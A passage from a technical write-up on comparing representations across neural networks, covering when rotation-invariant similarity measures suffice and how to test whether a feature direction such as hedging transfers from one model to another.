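| Are individual neurons better units than random directions? | The rotation test on native axes |
| Do two models use a feature in the same way? | The same intervention in both models |

Measures that ignore rotation are enough for questions about whole spaces, such as whether one embedding model can replace another in a search system that ranks documents by similarity. They can also show whether a translation is worth attempting, but they can't support a claim about a particular feature or neuron.

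A researcher can test whether a label from one model also applies in another. If a direction tracks hedging in the first model, the researcher can fit a map from that model to the second on ordinary text, then check whether the mapped direction separates hedged sentences from otherwise similar plain ones. The test sentences should cover several topics, so that a feature for one topic isn't mistaken for a feature for hedging. To use the label to explain the second model's behaviour, the researcher also needs to weaken the mapped direction and check whether the model hedges less.
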